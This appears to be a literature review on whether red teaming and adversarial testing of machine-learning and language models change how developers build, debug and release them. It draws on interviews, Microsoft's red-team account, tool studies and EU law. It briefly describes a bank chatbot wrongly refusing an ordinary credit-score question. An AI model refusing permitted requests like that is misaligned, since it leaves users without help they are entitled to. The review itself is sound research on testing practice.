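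Later papers mostly agree with the criticism. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track the problems, fix them and check the fixes. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes up Feffer and colleagues' argument and adds that outsiders will find it hard to ask for better tests if they don't know what developers tested.

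In Microsoft's account, Bullwinkel and colleagues welcome scepticism about how well current red teaming works and say that securing AI systems "will never be complete". They answer the complaint about vagueness fairly well by explaining how the team chooses targets and what it records. They do little about accountability, because readers still can't see what happened to most findings. The interviews in China give the critics some support from inside companies. Feffer and colleagues had warned that conflicts of interest might stop internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and a boss who wants the blue team to win is an example.

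### What happens after a finding

A finding can lead to a fix, a report or a regression test, which the team reruns after each change to check that an old fault hasn't come back.

| Source | Who attacks | How they choose targets | What happens to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A dedicated company team, with specialists | From the possible harm backwards | Product teams are responsible for fixes; no overall count |
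| Ren and colleagues | Mostly small teams, some with students or interns | Lists, clients, managers, hints from developers | Reports and suggested fixes; managers stopped one test |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Mostly PhD students | Earlier datasets, published lists of harms, real conversations | Datasets and papers; some work on fixes |
| Feffer and colleagues | Experts, crowdworkers, language models | Broad instructions or a chosen risk | Models released; details of fixes often missing |

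Regression tests are the least documented outcome. Microsoft's team says its findings can inform new benchmarks but doesn't say how often they do. An interviewee in China recalled a manager telling red teamers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any method documented online. This is reasonable for finding new failures, but it leaves nobody checking whether the old fixes still work.

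Retesting a language model takes more than one attempt, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in ten. If a developer makes a change that has no effect and tries the prompt once, the model will still pass 90% of the time. The unfixed fault would stay hidden through 22 attempts just under 10% of the time, and through 50 attempts about 0.5% of the time. Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times when it tested for gender bias, which would be enough to detect a fault this common.

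### How application teams debug

Most teams that build on a language model didn't train it and have no separate red team. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners for an hour each about applications such as banking chatbots and customer call summaries. The practitioners mostly steered the model through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the application combines with each user's message.

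Teams typically discovered failures when colleagues, testers or early users tried something unexpected. They then added a rule to the system prompt, tried a few inputs and waited for the next failure. One practitioner spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. Accuracy improved, "but at some point we just had to settle".

Practitioners usually judged a prompt change by reading a handful of outputs and relying on their impression. On one team, three developers held sessions of one or two hours in which they sent about 100 queries in total and checked the logs. If the results looked good, they settled on that prompt. Formal evaluation required someone to label every output by hand, and one practitioner could get this done only about once a month.

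Teams often kept their test cases as a simple list in a shared document. Some cases covered ordinary requests of varying difficulty, and others covered irrelevant questions, abuse or topics that could embarrass a client. Teams gave the sensitive cases high priority and sometimes hired outside vendors to help. Lee and Kahng recruited people who build applications, not red teamers, so this is the best sign in these studies that attacking one's own system has become part of ordinary development, though it comes from only five people.

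Lee and Kahng also describe red teaming as a "siloed, episodic exercise" whose findings rarely enter a lasting set of tests. They base this on earlier literature, not their interviews, so it isn't independent support for the 2024 criticism.

One tool makes it easier to keep tests for a language model's failures. When a user marks an answer as wrong and writes down the reason, the tool generates three similar inputs to check whether the problem recurs. It then suggests a change to the system prompt, adds the examples to the test set and runs the whole set again. In a controlled study, sixteen people produced larger test sets and more detailed instructions with the tool than with a simpler version.

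The tool also generates difficult inputs before any user complains. In a simulation with fixed rules about acceptable content, 64% of these inputs exposed a failure, as did 50% of inputs designed to make the model fail and 3% of imitations of typical user input. A team that tests only typical inputs would probably miss most of the failures that an attack could expose.

Users' written reasons explain why an answer is wrong, but they can easily be mistaken for an explanation of why the model gave it. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot refuses a question about credit scores because the customer also mentions applying for jobs. The user writes that the bot should answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with work. The cause could be an overly strict system prompt, or the model may react to the word "job" whatever the prompt says. To find out, the team could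 remove the suspected rule, change nothing else and ask the question repeatedly. Teams that can't change the model often don't need to do this, because a new rule that works is enough for them.

### Finding the step that failed

Debugging is harder when several agents share a task. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a search engine. For *XAGEN* (2025), Wang, Koh and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company, most of them developers. All 12 found the existing tools hard to learn. Agents often carried on after an error as if nothing had happened, and one practitioner sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a fix had worked. Practitioners wanted clearer logs and a way to tell which agent caused a failure.

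Suppose the bank gives its loan decisions to three agents. The first reads the form, the second calculates the score and the third writes the letter. An applicant with £45,000 a year, two open loans and one pet should score 33 and get the loan. But the first agent reads her income as £4,500, the second calculates a score of −7.5 and the third writes a refusal. The log shows that the first agent made the mistake, but not whether the cause was a bad scan or a general weakness in how the model reads numbers.

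*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) uses "attributing" a failure to mean assigning it to a component or step, which differs from the meaning in feature attribution. The meaning of "explainability" has shifted in a similar way. Wang and colleagues call their software an explainability tool, but it turns the log into a flowchart and has another language model judge each agent's output. The flowchart or the judgments may be more useful than SHAP for finding the faulty step, but neither shows what the model relied on.

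Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried the tool on workflows the researchers had set up to produce poor results. They rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard, but the study didn't measure whether they found faults faster or fixed them better. Some pasted the judge's reasons straight into their prompts, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Nobody checked whether the judge was right, so it's unclear whether they trusted it too much or were sensible to use its feedback.

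*Insights Generator* (2026) has stronger results because it measures how much experts improved an agent. Experts given a report based on a large collection of logs did better than those given a competing system's report, by 14.2 percentage points in one test. However, everyone in a group received the same report, so the difference might partly reflect one unusually good or bad report.

To check whether a model fails for lack of suitable data, *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) suggests adding the test cases to the training data and testing again. If the model still fails, a lack of data is probably not the main cause. The retrained model would be useful only for this diagnosis, because it has been trained on the test cases. The findings from the five interviews and the 12 interviews don't mention such experiments.

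### Interpretability and release decisions

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal calculations, and could in principle help the people who approve a release understand why the model failed a test. There is little sign of this in the public cases from before 2024. Besides red teaming, Feffer and colleagues commonly found evaluations that used toxicity scores, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks, all of which judge outputs. Microsoft's account, which covers work up to October 2024, doesn't mention interpretability tools in any of its five cases.

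None of these studies examines a release from 2026 or reports who reads interpretability results before a release, so they don't show whether the developers of the most advanced models now use such results to make release decisions. A developer could answer this in a system card, the report it publishes about a new model, by naming the people who read the results and stating which result would have delayed the release. Mentioning an interpretability tool would not be enough, since a developer can run one and publish the findings after it has decided to release the model.

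## What counts as a change in development practice

Whether attack-based diagnosis has changed development depends on what counts as a change, because a developer can run a test on every model and ignore the results. Many practitioners have heard of attacks on models, and some teams run them regularly. But there are few documented cases in which developers changed a model because of the results, and the clearest involves language models. These cases are too few to show that practice in general has changed, though it may have, since hardly any researchers have asked practitioners about it directly.

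### Knowledge, routine use and effect

A method can change practice to three different degrees, or grades.

| Grade | What has to be true | What it would look like at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Practitioners know of the method | An engineer can explain how to attack the loan model |
| Routine use | They apply it regularly | The team attacks every new version of the model |
| Effect | Its results alter a model, a dataset or a release decision | The team removes the pets rule because an attack exposed it |

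Practitioners can know about a model's weaknesses without having worked with it. In Kakkad and colleagues' 2026 survey, four of the eight participants who had worked with neural networks saw security weaknesses in generative adversarial networks, a type of model that produces artificial data. Only one of them had worked with that type.

Organisation D's team routinely scores its image detectors by how hard they are to fool, but Bhatt and colleagues don't report whether a score ever decided which detector the company used. Attacks did lead to changes in Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which went through several rounds of attack and repair. A change in practice across the field would require many teams to act on their results regularly.

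### A score that never blocked a release

Suppose the bank calculates a robustness score for every monthly release of its loan model. After two years it has 24 scores, and none has blocked a release. The bank uses the method routinely, but the release record doesn't show whether the score has had any effect.

Perhaps nobody has to act on the score, so even a model with a terrible score would be released. Or the bank may block only models that score below 0.5, when even its worst models score above 1. In both cases the bank would have released the same 24 models without calculating any scores.

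A score that works well could also never block a release. Engineers who know that the bank blocks any model that scores below 1.4 might test their models early, discard the weak ones and submit only those that pass. If they discarded ten models in two years, the score affected ten decisions.

Counting blocked releases is therefore a poor test of effect. A better test is to ask which decisions would have been different without the score, and to look for the answer in discarded models, changes to the training data and the notes explaining them. A score is also more likely to have an effect if the team sets a threshold in advance. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, which examined the test code of 11 open-source projects in 2023, describes such a threshold in a project called nupic, where a benchmark runs after every code change and fails if accuracy drops too far.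 The benchmark doesn't involve attacks, but a robustness score could be used the same way. The team could still override a failed test, but someone would have to decide to do so.

### The argument from silence

The argument that attack-based diagnosis did not change practice has two premises:

- If it had, practitioners would mention it when researchers ask them about debugging.
- They seldom mention it.

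When no interviewee mentions a method, this is stronger evidence that few practitioners use it if those who do would be likely to mention it. Suppose half of all practitioners attack their own models to diagnose them. If 80% of these would say so in an interview about debugging, the chance that none of 20 interviewees mentions it is about one in 27,000. If only 10% would say so, the chance is 36%.

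Many would probably not say so. In most studies, the researchers never asked. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues left out failures that didn't involve an attacker, and researchers who later studied monitoring asked about incidents in general. Prompting makes a large difference. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents mentioned evasion only three times when asked an open question about security, but 54 people gave reasons for considering it relevant after the researchers described it.

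Practitioners may also use another name for the practice, as Organisation E's quality assurance team might.

Attack tests can also run without practitioners noticing. Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the providers to supply robust algorithms. A customer might never learn what attacks a provider had tried. Kumar and colleagues also hoped that attack tests would become part of the automatic checks that run when a developer submits code. Engineers might seldom think about or mention such a test.

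Attack-based diagnosis means attacking a model to learn something about it, so tests whose results nobody reads don't count. An engineer will probably remember a test failure that forced her to change the model. Hidden tests could therefore conceal a lot of routine use, but probably not many changes to models.

In most of these studies, practitioners seldom mention the method. But the studies can't show how practice has changed over time, because their participants and questions differed.

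| Study | People | Subject | Attacks on their own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, 2020 | Staff at about 20 organisations that use explanation tools | Explanation techniques | Three companies ran attacks or similar searches |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 practitioners, recruited on a platform for freelancers | Obstacles to defending models | Almost none before release |
| Leest and colleagues, 2025 | 37 people at six organisations | Monitoring and incidents | None mentioned |
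| Lee and Kahng, 2026 | Five people who build applications on language models | Writing and testing prompts | Some test cases contained abuse or sensitive topics |

This table doesn't establish that the practice faded after 2020 and came back with language models, because the studies put different questions to different kinds of practitioners. People asked about techniques in 2020 had more reason to mention altered inputs than people asked in 2025 how an incident had come to light. The 2026 interviewees also worked on applications that anyone can attack by typing a sentence. To measure a trend, researchers would have to put the same question to similar practitioners in different years.

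The best evidence for the argument comes from the 2023 interviews by Mink and colleagues, because the interviewers raised the subject of attacks. The interviews make it fairly unlikely that routine use was widespread among practitioners like the 21 interviewed. They are much weaker evidence about large companies with their own testing teams.

### The argument from red teaming

The opposite argument is that attacks must have changed how companies develop models, because companies now employ people to attack their own. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe PyRIT, an open-source tool the team built to automate part of the work.

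This is good evidence of routine use at Microsoft, and the repairs to Phi-3 are evidence that this use had an effect. But it isn't clear how many other companies have similar teams, or how often those teams' findings lead to changes.

Developers have changed some language models in response to attacks. It is much less certain that they used the attacks to find out what the models rely on, because red teaming seldom shows why a model failed.

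The spread of red teaming also doesn't show that developers adopted it because attacks had proved useful for finding faults.

### Security practice, incidents, customers and law

Traditional software security is the most obvious alternative explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how the Code Red computer worm exploited an error in a single line of Microsoft's server software in July 2001. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix all its known security bugs, and paired security experts with developers. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching security flaws before release, which 122 organisations had adopted in some form by 2020.

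Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Kumar and colleagues worked for Microsoft, and other differences between the versions could explain part of the fall. Still, few findings have a clearer effect on development than a two-month halt, though this halt was unrelated to attacks on machine learning models.

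Red teaming was part of the same tradition. According to Kumar and colleagues, by 2020 it was standard for critical security applications but largely unexplored for machine learning. They credit Facebook with the first AI red team, although Bullwinkel and colleagues date Microsoft's own team to 2018. A company that already red-teamed its software could extend the practice to models without believing that attacks help with diagnosis.

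Public incidents are hard to separate from security practice, since Code Red prompted Microsoft's new process. An incident can also make companies worry about one kind of attack. A financial technology company told Kumar and colleagues that it feared inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay", Microsoft's chatbot. Such a company would probably test for offensive output before looking for rules like the bank's preference for pet owners.

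Customers can demand tests too. Kumar and colleagues report that the US government requires red teaming of the critical security software it buys. Organisation C developed its explainability score because clients wanted one, but a team can calculate a score for a client every month without using it to find faults.

The newest of these causes is law. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk here means that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. These providers must evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and mitigate such risks. The European Commission (2025) says they can rely on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice to comply.

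This duty requires a small number of providers to do adversarial testing. Its stated aim is to reduce risks, so it is meant to affect models, but the clause on testing doesn't specify a result that must delay a release. The duty also doesn't apply to a model with a single narrow task, such as the bank's.

Article 55 cannot have caused the earliest red teaming, because Microsoft had its red team seven years before the duty applied. Companies that started testing later may have done so in anticipation of the law, and some of the testing and documentation since August 2025 may exist only because of it. Researchers could check this by comparing providers just above and just below the systemic-risk threshold, before and after that date.

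The best evidence that attacks spread because they are useful for diagnosis would come from teams under none of these outside pressures. The Danish Technological Institute comes close to being such a case, because nobody is trying to fool its laptop robots and Article 55 doesn't cover them. But when researchers published in 2026, the planned search for failures they had developed there was not yet part of the institute's regular testing.

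### What code repositories show

Interviews and surveys depend on what people say about their own work, which can be wrong. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites a study of open-source Android apps that found that only 8% had automated tests and that developers' impressions of their testing differed significantly from what they actually did.

The same paper cites Santos, who found that 65.19% of the Python machine learning projects he examined used at least one software testing library. That figure covers ordinary software tests, so it doesn't show how many projects attack their models.

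*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) examined the tests in 11 projects. It found security and privacy tests in five of them, where they made up between 0.3% and 6.5% of all tests. These tests covered things like encryption and who may read which data. The study also has a category for explainability, but one of its examples is code that scores parts of a neural network so that the least important can be removed to make the network smaller. A search for importance scores in code would therefore count some uses that aren't explanations.

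*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 public tools for testing robustness. Evasion attacks account for 89.1% of the attacks the tools support. On 21 January 2026, only five of the tools had received a change to their main code in the past 180 days, while 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owner. The researchers estimate that half of such tools go 180 days without a change within about 3.4 years of their start, and that only 30% are still active after five years.

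They also counted how many new stars each tool received per year on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Users give stars to projects that interest them.

| Tool | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 614 | 769 | 843 | 837 |
| CleverHans | 972 | 540 | 360 | 221 |
| Foolbox | 501 | 367 | 233 | 151 |
| TextAttack | 0 | 622 | 449 | 332 |
| PromptBench | 0 | 0 | 1,386 | 319 |
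| All 28 tools, added up | 2,899 | 5,391 | 4,666 | 2,823 |

New stars fell by almost half between 2021 and 2025, although the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attracted slightly more. The practice doesn't appear to be spreading, but there are other possible explanations for the decline. Stars don't measure use, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of adoption by industry. An inactive tool may still work well. About 79% of the tools come from universities, where work on software often slows down once the paper is out or the funding ends. Only three of the 28 are designed for large language models, and PyRIT isn't among them, so some interest may have moved to newer tools.

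Public documents are another source of evidence, although developers write them themselves. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 65% included a safety evaluation, often a superficial one. This suggests that some form of safety testing is common, but a safety evaluation need not involve attacks or lead to any changes.

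*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) extends this kind of research to agents by examining the tests, evaluations and benchmarks in 157 popular open-source projects. The researchers chose projects with enough material to examine, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many agent projects have no tests.

Researchers could measure routine use by counting the projects that run an attack library as part of their regular tests. To measure effect, they would have to find changes to a model or its training data that developers attribute to the result of an attack. Owotogbe and colleagues measured neither, because they studied the tools' own repositories rather than the projects that use them.
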